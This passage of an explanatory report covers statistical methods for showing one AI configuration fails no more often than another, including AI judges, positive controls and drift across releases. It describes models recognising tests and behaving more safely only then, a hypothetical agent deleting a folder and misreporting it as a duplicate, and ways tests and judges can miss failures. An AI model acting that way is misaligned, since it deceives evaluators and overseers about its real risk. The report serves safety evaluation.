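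Published reports often omit the information readers need to correct for this. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A ratio based on prompts could therefore differ from one based on answers, which are what users receive.

### Running the dangerous tasks more often

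Since precision depends on the number of failures, it helps to test on tasks where failures are likely. Suppose that 1% of ordinary tasks involve deleting files, and that the reference fails in 2% of those and never in other tasks. Its overall failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. A laboratory that tests only file-deletion tasks needs 6,400 runs to see 128 failures, instead of 640,000.

To estimate the overall rate, the laboratory multiplies the failure rate on each kind of task by that kind's share of ordinary use and adds the results. Statisticians call the general method *importance sampling*. It requires accurate shares, but the greater danger is that the candidate fails on tasks the laboratory did not think to test. Suppose the candidate is as safe as the reference at deleting files but also fails in 2 of every 10,000 other tasks. Its true ratio is about 2, but a test restricted to file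 deletion will show a ratio of 1.

The laboratory could add 6,400 runs of other tasks as a check. It would expect only one or two failures there, and because those tasks make up 99% of use, each failure would count as much as 99 failures in file deletion. One such failure would almost double the candidate's estimated failure rate. Reweighting therefore brings back the problem of small counts unless the other tasks are almost free of failures for both configurations.

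The choice of dangerous tasks also has to be fair to both configurations. Choosing tasks that the reference has failed in the past can favour the candidate, as OpenAI's hard prompts may have done. A laboratory could instead choose tasks by their content, such as those that give the agent permission to delete files.

Some researchers go further and search automatically for prompts that cause failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching the wrong prompts. A laboratory cannot reweight the prompts it finds without knowing how often users would send them.

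### Extrapolating to rare failures

Jones and colleagues propose a different method, which forecasts failures that a test has not yet produced. It relies on variation in a model's answers. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance of compliance the request's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful sentence, a developer can calculate the probability directly from the model without waiting for the sentence to appear.

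The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of each request in a small test.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Plot −ln(−ln *p*) against the logarithm of how rare each request is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The points tend to lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the probability for the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

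Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

That accuracy is impressive for a forecast across two orders of magnitude, and it could be enough to warn a developer that a failure is coming, but it is far too coarse for a margin of 1.5. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how many requests would have a high chance of causing a harmful answer were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. For power-seeking and similar behaviour, the factor was about 11.

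A ratio would still be accurate if the forecasts for both configurations were wrong by the same factor, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. Their closest test was to forecast which of two AI models, used as attackers with the same computing budget, would find the more dangerous request. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Even when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right only 79% of the time.

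To compare two configurations with this method, a regulator would have to assume that the straight line holds for both well beyond the tested range, and that future requests resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study changes in the kinds of request, although attackers adapt to each new model. The method is also expensive for agents because no single sentence represents a failure, so a laboratory would have to repeat each task many times. In the experiment closest to this, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request.

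### Counting milder events

A laboratory can also count a more common event that tends to precede the failure, such as an agent's attempt to delete a file without permission, whether or not a safeguard stops it. As Kaur notes, a failure rate depends on the scoring rule, and a stricter rule can raise the measured rate of a harm enough to make testing practical.

Suppose the reference makes such an attempt in 2% of runs and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, which gives the familiar 2 failures in 10,000. A test with 6,400 runs of each configuration would then produce about 128 attempts by each, enough for a margin of 1.5 on attempts. What this implies for failures depends on how often attempts succeed:

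ratio of failures = ratio of attempts × (candidate's success rate ÷ reference's success rate)

The ratio of attempts matches the ratio of failures only if an attempt is equally likely to succeed in both configurations. If the developer has loosened the filter that blocks deletions, and 1 attempt in 50 now succeeds instead of 1 in 100, the ratio of attempts can be 1 while the ratio of failures is 2. Milder events such as attempts are therefore least reliable when the change affects a safeguard.

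The rosiglitazone trials are also a warning because results differed between related outcomes. Friedrich and colleagues extended their analysis from 154 heart attacks to a wider group of problems caused by poor blood supply to the heart, with up to 663 reports, and again found an increased risk. But for strokes and related problems, they found no sign of harm and some suggestion of benefit.

Milder events are still useful for rejecting candidates. A candidate that attempts twice as many unauthorised deletions is probably more dangerous unless its safeguards have improved. To pass a candidate based on its attempts, the laboratory also needs evidence about how often attempts succeed, and it can get some by replaying the same attempts against both configurations' safeguards.

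### Priors and earlier tests

Bayesian methods combine the test data with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each ratio was before the test. They never require dividing by zero, and they give an answer even with hardly any data.

Suppose a regulator believes that most updates change little and adopts a prior centred on a ratio of 1, with 95% of its probability between 0.68 and 1.48. The top of that range is below the threshold of 1.5, so the candidate passes before anyone has tested it. After 3 failures against 2, the upper bound moves only to 1.49, and the candidate still passes because of the prior.

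A weak prior distorts the result less, but it still affects it. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior, a candidate with no failures passes a margin of 1.5 after three reference failures instead of five. If the candidate were exactly at the margin, three failures would all come from the reference 6.4% of the time, well above the 2.5% that the rule is supposed to allow. Wei and colleagues found an 8.6% error rate with the same prior. A regulator who wants to use a prior should require the developer to show, by simulation, how often the test would pass a candidate at the margin.

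A prior on the reference configuration's failure rate alone is easier to defend, because it can come from real runs. Medical researchers do something similar with control groups from earlier trials. The rosiglitazone data described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* include 54 trials of the drug, 36 of which had no events in at least one group. The data also include 64 studies of other drugs, which add information about how often control patients have events.

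Zero failures in both configurations can still be informative if the failure rate without safeguards is known from other data. *Confidence limits for the averted infections ratio* makes this point about trials of drugs that prevent infection. If researchers know how many people would have been infected without any drug, zero infections in both groups show that both drugs work well. Similarly, suppose the underlying model fails in 20 of every 10,000 runs without safeguards, and neither the candidate nor the reference fails in 10,000 runs each. Then, with 95% confidence, each configuration's safeguards prevent at least 85% of failures. This still doesn't show whether one configuration fails 1.5 times as often as the other, because both rates could be anywhere between zero and 3 in 10,000.

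Reusing runs of the reference helps more. If earlier tests have measured its failure rate almost exactly, the term 1/*b* nearly disappears, and the candidate needs only about 64 failures for 90% power at a margin of 1.5. In the running example, that takes 320,000 new runs instead of 1.28 million. The laboratory has to assume that the reference, the tasks and the grader have not changed since the earlier tests. If a new grader catches more failures than the old one did, it raises only the candidate's measured failure rate, and the effect no longer cancels in the ratio. Grading a new batch of reference runs alongside the candidate's would reveal a large change, but the batch would need to contain many failures to reveal a small one.

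## Whether the test could have detected a difference

A laboratory can count hundreds of failures, calculate a narrow interval and still pass a candidate that is far more dangerous than the reference. This happens when something in the test, such as its tasks or its grader, makes the two configurations look alike. Such a test lacks *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this for clinical trials as the ability to distinguish a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. For AI, it means the ability to show a difference in safety if one exists.

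### Why a poor test can help a candidate pass

Suppose a company wants to show that a new painkiller works better than a placebo, but half the patients forget to take their tablets. The two groups become more alike, so the trial probably finds no difference. Now suppose the company only wants to show that the painkiller is not much worse than an old one. If patients in both groups forget their tablets, the groups again become more alike, but this now helps the company, and a drug that does nothing could pass.

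The FDA therefore treats superiority and non-inferiority trials differently. A trial that finds one treatment better than another has shown that it could detect a difference, but a successful non-inferiority trial generally has not. Researchers who hope to find no difference also have less reason to run the trial carefully.

Some faults in a trial make non-inferiority harder to show. For example, imprecise measurement widens the confidence interval. The dangerous faults shrink the difference between the groups, which can let a worse treatment pass. These include patients who skip doses, patients who would have recovered anyway and outcomes that doctors misclassify.

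When a trial has no direct proof of sensitivity, the FDA asks for indirect evidence. Similar trials must have regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and the new trial must closely follow their design and conduct. Past trials for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies don't meet the first requirement, because effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in good trials. *A victim of its own progress* describes a similar problem in migraine prevention, where about 21% of patients respond well to a placebo.

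### The three-arm trial

The direct remedy is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference, and the comparison between the old drug and the new one is meaningful. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* points out that without a placebo group, the trial's own data cannot show that it was able to detect a difference. The placebo group can be smaller than the other two, so fewer patients go without treatment.

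Ethics limits the use of this design. The FDA considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, so researchers cannot withhold clot-dissolving drugs from heart attack patients. If patients risk only discomfort, the FDA generally considers a placebo acceptable as long as they are fully informed and nobody pressures them.

People disagree about when a placebo group is ethical. *Placebo Ethics* (2023) criticises Temple and Ellenberg, who defended placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants, for treating suicide as the only relevant harm of untreated depression. It argues that mental anguish, lost jobs and damaged relationships matter too. Few non-inferiority trials include a placebo group. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* suggests that one would probably have been unethical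 in most of the trials it reviewed.

Trials that look for side effects are the closer parallel to AI safety tests, and they need a different third group. The FDA says that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does. This treatment is called a *positive control*. If the trial misses the side effect even with the positive control, finding none with the new drug is weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause it. An AI laboratory can use a positive control without the ethical problem, because failures in an isolated test harm nobody. But the control is useful only if it reveals the particular ways AI comparisons lose sensitivity.

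### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Easy tasks produce few failures. This mostly hurts a developer who has to meet a ratio margin, because a handful of failures cannot rule out a ratio of 1.5. But few failures make a difference margin easier to meet. If neither configuration fails in 1,000 easy runs, the upper bound for the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the candidate would easily meet a margin of 2 points even if it would do much worse than the reference on harder tasks.

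A ratio test can still miss a new risk if the tasks produce many failures but do not use what has changed. Suppose an update gives an agent a web browser, through which attackers can hijack it. If the laboratory uses only coding tasks that never open the browser, each configuration might fail 128 times in 640,000 runs. The 95% interval for the ratio of failure rates would be 0.78 to 1.28, and the candidate would pass with the browser untested.

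Very hard tasks limit how large the ratio of failure rates can be. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the reference's failure rate. If the reference fails in more than two-thirds of test runs, no candidate, however dangerous, can exceed a margin of 1.5.

Repeated attempts can push a test towards this ceiling. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines a study that sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and in effect counted a success if any were harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 attempts. For a model that does so 10% of the time, the chance is almost 100%. The ratio by this measure is only 1.02, although the second model is ten times as likely to give a harmful answer on any single attempt.

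The opposite fault is weak *elicitation*, where the tester does not try hard enough to bring out unsafe behaviour. A tester who sends one polite request and stops when the system refuses may miss behaviour that a determined user would find.

### The auditor that was too strong

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Norwegian research centre SimulaMet, shows that trying harder can also reduce a test's sensitivity. It describes SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models when no suitable benchmark exists. The tool uses three AI models. An *auditor* plays the user and probes for unsafe behaviour, a *target* responds, and a *judge* rates the severity of any failure in the conversation. SimpleAudit averages these ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models.

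The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each came in an ordinary version and an *abliterated* one, modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The abliterated versions served as positive controls because they were about as capable as the originals but less safe. Each combination of models ran ten times on each of eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios.

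SimpleAudit distinguished the two versions well when the auditor and judge had 35 or 122 billion parameters. If one picks a run of the ordinary version and a run of the abliterated version at random, the ordinary one has the higher score at least 89% of the time. But with the 35-billion judge, the stronger auditor separated them less well than the weaker one:

| Size of target | Ordinary version scores higher, 35-billion auditor | Ordinary version scores higher, 122-billion auditor |
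|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 89.0% |
| 9 billion | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 35 billion | 100% | 99.5% |

When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as a stronger auditor, the ordinary models' scores fell towards those of the abliterated models, which were already near the bottom. The ordinary models' scores ended up in a narrow band, and the differences between them disappeared. SimulaMet's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* says the scores were pushed towards zero. Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" because a weak auditor misses everything and one that is too strong destroys the signal.

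Each percentage in the table comes from only ten runs of each version, and the interval for the 89% figure is 71% to 100%, so the individual drops are uncertain, although all three are in the same direction. This part of the study also covered only eight scenarios and measured average severity rather than failure rates.

In a second experiment in the same study, Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios. At 4 billion parameters, Borealis scored 27.9 and Gemma 13.7. At 1 billion, they scored 4.6 and 3.8, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two smallest models may be equally unsafe, but the test could hardly have detected a difference when both scored below 5, near its floor.

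Gautam and colleagues recommend matching the auditor to the capability of the models under test. Because a developer could choose a weak auditor and call it a good match, they suggest that independent reviewers rerun the test with a stronger one. A regulator could also require a pilot test to confirm that the reference fails often enough to count, but in well under two-thirds of runs.

### Models that recognise a test

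Capable models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave more safely than in ordinary use. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri has included measures against this since January 2026. Gautam and colleagues turned those measures off when they ran Petri on their much smaller models, and left open whether recognition matters in models that small.

If both configurations recognise the test equally often, and recognising it lowers their failure rates by the same factor, the effect cancels in the ratio. Otherwise it can reverse the result. Suppose the reference would fail in 2 of every 10,000 runs and the candidate in 6, but the candidate recognises 70% of the test runs and never fails in those, while the reference recognises none. The candidate will then show 1.8 failures per 10,000 runs, which gives a ratio of 0.9 when the true ratio is 3. Newer models are usually more capable,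 so the candidate will probably recognise tests more often than the reference, and the error would then favour approval.

A laboratory can reduce the problem by building tasks from real conversations and comparing the results with failures in actual use, but running the same recognisable tasks more often cannot solve it.

### How false alarms hide a tenfold increase

Most large AI tests use an AI judge to decide which runs are failures, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of logs. As in the earlier grading example, the observed failure rate is *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of failures the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe runs it wrongly flags.

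Suppose the reference fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs and the candidate in 10. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, which sounds respectable. In 10,000 runs of each configuration, it will flag on average:

reference: 0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100.9 runs

candidate: 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 = 108.9 runs

The observed ratio is 108.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 1.08, although the candidate is ten times as dangerous. More runs make this wrong answer more precise:

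| Runs of each configuration | Expected 95% interval | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 to 1.41 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 to 1.18 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 to 1.11 | 10 |

With this judge, the candidate would typically pass a margin of 1.5 with only 10,000 runs. With a perfect judge, a test of that size would produce about one failure for the reference, too few for any candidate to pass. The false alarms raise the counts and so narrow the interval, which makes a small test look like a large one. The candidate would actually have to fail about 58 times as often as the reference before the observed ratio reached 1.5.

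There is a simple way to estimate the damage. When *f* is much smaller than *s*:

observed ratio − 1 ≈ (true ratio − 1) × share of the reference's flagged runs that are real failures

In the example, only about 1 in 112 of the reference's flagged runs is a real failure, so an excess of 9 shrinks to about 0.08. A laboratory that reads a few hundred flagged runs and finds almost no real failures should therefore distrust its ratio.

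*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen group of judges rated 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The designers had accepted more false alarms so that the judges would miss fewer hazards. With those error rates, a model that gives hazardous responses 20% of the time would be flagged only 1.1 times as often as one that gives them 10% of the time. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference partly so that these errors cancel out, but its documentation warns that this may not happen in every comparison.

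### Judges that treat the two configurations differently

If the judge has the same error rates for both configurations, as assumed so far, its errors can pull the ratio towards 1 but not past 1. If the error rates differ, the ratio can move in either direction. Suppose the candidate in the example writes clearer logs, so the judge wrongly flags only 0.9% of its safe runs instead of 1%. The candidate will then have 98.9 flagged runs per 10,000 and look slightly safer than the reference, even though it fails ten times as often.

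A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make their failure rates look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a hypothetical example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, that system appears to fail 46% of the time. If it catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, that system appears to fail 60% of the time. The paper also gives a real example, in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

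*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often such differences occur between versions of coding agents. The main data came from 35 published sets of fixes for software bugs. Automated tests had already established which fixes worked, so Li could compare AI judges' verdicts with the test results. Three judges each assessed 20 pairs of versions on 250 bugs. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts seemed to establish that the new version was better when the automated tests could not.

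The judges wrongly accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable, perhaps because a good agent's mistakes look more convincing. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent on the same bugs. If the pattern also holds for unsafe behaviour, judges will miss more failures from a capable candidate than from an older reference, which would help the candidate pass. Li studied only whether code worked, so this would need to be checked for safety.

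In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on whether the agent completed the task.

Laboratories sometimes check a judge by having it regrade a set of old, labelled outputs. Li points out that this can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it misgrades the new version's outputs, because the set contains none of them.

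### Checking runs by hand

For rare failures, the most useful human work is to read every flagged run. In the running example, the reference configuration fails 128 times in 640,000 runs. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs will flag about 6,500 runs, of which 115 are real failures. Reading the flagged runs of both configurations at two minutes each would take about 430 hours. That is a lot of work but possible, and it removes all the false alarms if the readers are accurate.

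Failures that the judge missed are harder to find. The reference's 633,000 unflagged runs would include only about 13, so reading 5,000 of those runs at random would give about a 10% chance of finding even one. Yet these misses can change the result. Suppose the candidate really fails twice as often as the reference, or 256 times, but the judge catches only half of its failures. After human checking, the candidate has 128 confirmed failures and the reference has 115. The ratio is 1.11 with an upper bound of 1.43, so the candidate passes.

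A laboratory can look for failures that the first judge missed more efficiently by choosing which unflagged runs to read. It could use a second judge that flags runs more readily, or search the logs for particular commands, such as those that delete files. This finds more failures than random sampling, but only the kinds that the search covers.

Another approach is to plant failures. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) puts known faults into correct records of AI agents doing clinical work, then measures how often judges can tell the two versions apart. It grades the faults by potential harm and separates those that change the final answer from those that don't, which a judge that sees only the answer may miss. It also examines whether judges favour agents from their own model family. A laboratory could plant 400 failures in logs from each configuration. If the judge catches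 90% of them, the margin of error for each configuration is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the judge catches 90% of failures from one configuration but only 50% from the other.

The choice of judge can change how many serious failures a test counts. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious in Gautam and colleagues' study, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless, and the two largest local judges rated about 10% that way. When GPT-5 rated the same failures again, it downgraded 4% of them to minor or harmless.

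Human readers also make mistakes, and MLCommons found that answers to jailbreak prompts are hard for trained people to grade. Readers should not know which configuration produced a run, but hiding this does not prevent every bias. The FDA warns that doctors who know every patient is receiving an active drug may tend to record everyone as improved. Similarly, a reader who expects both configurations to be safe may mark failures from both as safe. Planting some failures among the runs they read would show whether this is happening.

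### Correcting the rates statistically

If a laboratory knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges by estimating *s* and *f* from runs that people have labelled, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses its statistical behaviour. In the tenfold example, if the error rates are exactly right, the correction turns the observed rates of 100.9 and 108.9 per 10,000 into the true rates of 1 and 10.

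When failures are rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate *f* can make the corrected ratio badly wrong. If the laboratory estimates *f* as 0.99% instead of 1%, the corrected rates are about 2.1 and 11.1, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5.2. If it estimates 1.01%, the reference's corrected failure rate is negative. Estimating *f* to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million labelled safe runs. The correction is therefore practical when failures are common, but for failures as rare as these, reading the flagged runs would take far less work.

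The correction is also unstable when the judge can barely tell safe runs from failures, because *s* − *f* is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point and adds that reusing one set of labelled runs for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each model.

Li tested that assumption by correcting the new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version. The average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. The correction removes the shrinkage that shared errors cause, but it enlarges any error specific to the new version, because it divides that error by *s* − *f*.

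Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. Adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. But when safety failures are rare, 80 randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly include none, so a laboratory would still need to use the judge to choose which runs people should read.

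### Positive controls for AI

These faults can occur together, and a laboratory may not think to check for each one. A positive control tests their combined effect. The laboratory takes a configuration it knows to be less safe, runs it on the same tasks and with the same judge as the reference and the candidate, and checks whether the test detects the difference.

There are several ways to make such a control, and each checks a different part of the test:

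| Control | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Replace 128 of the reference's 640,000 logs with logs that contain a known failure | The judge and the analysis |
| Weakened safeguards | Turn off a filter, or delete a safety rule from the system prompt | The tasks, the elicitation, the judge and the analysis |
| A mixture | Use the version without safeguards for a small share of runs | The same, with an adjustable failure rate |

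The mixture makes it easy to set the size of the defect. If the version without safeguards fails *U* times as often as the reference and the laboratory wants a control that fails *G* times as often, then:

share of runs without safeguards = (*G* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)

Suppose the reference fails in 2 of every 10,000 runs and the version without safeguards fails in 20, so *U*, the ratio of their failure rates, is 10. A control that fails twice as often as the reference would take 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%, of its runs from the version without safeguards. The laboratory could reuse reference runs for the rest, so it would need only about 71,000 new runs for a control of 640,000 runs. It would have to measure *U* separately, with careful human grading, because using the judge under test would hide the judge's errors.

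This control is a capable model without safeguards, and it could do harm if it escaped from the test environment or someone stole it. The laboratory therefore has to protect it at least as carefully as the candidate.

### Gross defects and subtle ones

A test that detects a model with no safeguards may still miss a smaller difference. The table illustrates this for three controls. It shows what the judge from the earlier example, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would report when the reference fails in 2 of every 10,000 runs and each configuration has 640,000 runs.

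| Control's true ratio | Observed ratio | 95% interval | Result with a margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.73 | 2.66 to 2.81 | Worse than the margin |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.12 to 1.20 | Pass |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.05 | Pass |

A laboratory that used only the first control would conclude that its test worked. The second control is also misleading. Its interval excludes 1, so the test has detected a difference, but a configuration ten times as dangerous as the reference still passes.

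Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. Regulators worry about increases of around 5 milliseconds. The FDA advises that a study include a drug with a known effect on the interval as a control, and show a statistically significant increase with it. But if the control's effect is too large, detecting it leaves doubt about whether the study could detect an increase of 5 milliseconds. Researchers can then look at times when the effect is weaker, or they can use a control with an effect close to 5 milliseconds. The FDA also expects the control's measured effect to be similar to its usual one.

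An AI laboratory can do the same with *graded controls* close to the margin. For a margin of 1.5, it could use one control with a true ratio of 2 and perhaps another with a ratio of 1.5. The regulator could require each control's interval to exclude 1, which would catch tests that are too small, and to include the control's known ratio, which would catch tests that shrink differences. The judge in the table would fail the second condition with all three controls. If people read the flagged runs and removed the false alarms, the control with a true ratio of 2 would have about 230 confirmed failures, compared with 115 for the reference. Its interval would be 1.60 to 2.50, which meets both conditions.

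This answers the objection about the size of a defect, but some kinds of defect are also harder to notice. A model without safeguards may delete a folder openly, while a candidate might delete the same folder and report that it was a duplicate. Mixing in fewer of the blatant failures makes them rarer, but each one is still as easy to notice. A laboratory therefore needs controls that fail in different ways, including some whose failures resemble ordinary work, and it should ask someone outside the team that built the judge to design them.

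Test recognition needs its own control, because there is no particular reason to expect a model without safeguards to behave well when it recognises a test. A developer could try to train a version that behaves safely when it recognises a test and fails more often otherwise. If that version passes, the regulator has no reason to rely on the same tasks to test a candidate that might do the same.

If a control does not meet its conditions, the regulator should treat the candidate's result as missing, whether it was a pass or a fail. The laboratory can save money by running the controls first and repairing the test, if necessary, before testing the candidate.

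## Choosing the reference and preventing drift across releases

If the reference is unacceptable, a candidate can pass a well-run ratio test and still be unacceptable. Choosing the reference is therefore as important as choosing the margin.

Medical researchers face the same problem. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* says that a non-inferiority trial presupposes an established treatment backed by strong evidence, and that comparing two unproven treatments typically teaches little. In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2007) says the standard treatment's effect should be substantial, precisely estimated and relevant to the new trial's setting. The AI equivalent is a reference with a low, precisely known failure rate, measured in conditions like those the candidate will face.

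### Four possible references

The same candidate can pass or fail depending on the reference. Suppose it fails in 4 of every 10,000 runs and the margin is 1.5:

| Reference | Its failures per 10,000 runs | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous release | 3.5 | 1.14 | Pass |
| The first release the regulator accepted | 2 | 2.00 | Fail |
| A competitor's system | 6 | 0.67 | Pass |
| The people who do the job now | 5 | 0.80 | Pass |

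The previous release is the best reference for finding out what an update changed. The developer still runs it, so a laboratory can give both configurations the same tools and tasks, and monitoring shows how often it fails in real use. However, this reference changes with every release. Using the first accepted release keeps the reference fixed, but it gradually becomes outdated.

A competitor's system is harder to test because a laboratory can rarely see the system prompt or filters, and the competitor can change them during the test.

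The existing human process matters most as a reference when an AI system takes over people's work. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). But often nobody has measured how frequently people fail at the job, and people may also fail in different ways from the AI system.

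### Replacing one of two human reviewers

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example of a human reference. In government purchasing, two people usually score each supplier's bid independently and then resolve any discrepancies. A pilot system replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. The designers did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers.

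The small gap in inconsistency described earlier was 3.0% for two-person reviews versus 2.8% for human-AI reviews. The paper concludes that the new process can be safely adopted, with continued monitoring.

But 200 synthetic cases are too few to show that it is "no worse". If each case counts once, each process had about 6 inconsistent cases, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.33 to 3.05. The new process could therefore be three times as inconsistent as the old one. At this baseline, a laboratory would need about 4,100 cases per process for a 90% chance of passing a margin of 1.5, though a paired analysis could reduce that number. (Since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, the published rates may be averages of several scores instead of counts of cases, and the real interval could be narrower.)

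The paper also sets a threshold of 5%, which by its own formula should limit the difference between the two processes. Instead, it compares the new process's rate of 2.8% with this threshold, treating it as an absolute ceiling. Meeting a ceiling cannot show that one process is no worse than another. The new process may not even meet it, because 6 inconsistent cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.4%. If the paper had used 5 percentage points as a margin for the difference, the new process would have passed, because the upper bound on the difference is about 3 points. But that margin would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%.

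Even with more cases, the test would measure only agreement, because nobody knows the right scores. Two reviewers who both overrate well-written bids will agree and both be wrong. An AI reviewer may also fail in ways that no human pair would, for example if a supplier hides instructions to the AI in its bid. The 200 cases show only that disagreement probably did not rise more than threefold.

### How small increases add up

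*Drift* is the worsening that can build up over many releases when each one only needs to be about as safe as the one before. If each of ten releases fails 1.2 times as often as its predecessor, the last one fails 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as often as the original. In the running example, the failure rate rises from 2 to 12.4 in 10,000, even though every release is within a margin of 1.5 relative to its predecessor. The third release already exceeds that margin relative to the original, failing 1.7 times as often. If every release were exactly at the margin, the tenth would fail about 58 times as often as the original.

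The test also becomes easier to pass as the system gets worse. If a laboratory always runs each configuration 640,000 times, the first release in this chain has about a 46% chance of passing. By the tenth release, failures are common enough that the interval is less than half as wide on the logarithmic scale, and a candidate with 1.2 times its predecessor's failure rate passes about 99% of the time.

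Drift can be a problem even when releases do not get steadily worse. Suppose each release is equally likely to multiply the failure rate by 1.2 or to divide it by 1.2. After ten releases, there is a 17% chance that the system fails more than twice as often as the original.

Some proposed rules can allow drift across releases. For updates, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests arguing that there is "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version". The reference then moves with each release, and the test is easiest to pass when there is little data. The paper also calls for safety indicators to stay within bounds declared in advance, which would limit drift as long as nobody moves the bounds.

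### Biocreep in medicine

The corresponding worry in medicine is that a series of slightly worse drugs will end with one that does nothing. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often this would happen. In the first trial, patients on placebo had events at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the ten non-inferiority trials that followed, a new drug had to keep at least half of the current drug's estimated effect. The paper classed a drug as ineffective if the placebo event rate was at most 1.10 times the drug's, and ran 1,000 chains for each combination of assumptions.

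The table gives the highest percentage of chains that approved an ineffective drug when each trial stopped at 100 events:

| Assumptions | Chains with an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random between trials | 13.3% |
| The share of patients who respond falls steadily | 16.3% |
| The share falls steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the old drug's effect | 48% |

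These are the worst cases, and when each drug worked equally well in every trial, the figure was below 1% in six of the nine combinations. Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare as long as the constancy assumption holds and researchers use suitable methods. Larger trials helped less when the share of responders was falling, and with 500 events the worst figure was still 10.2%.

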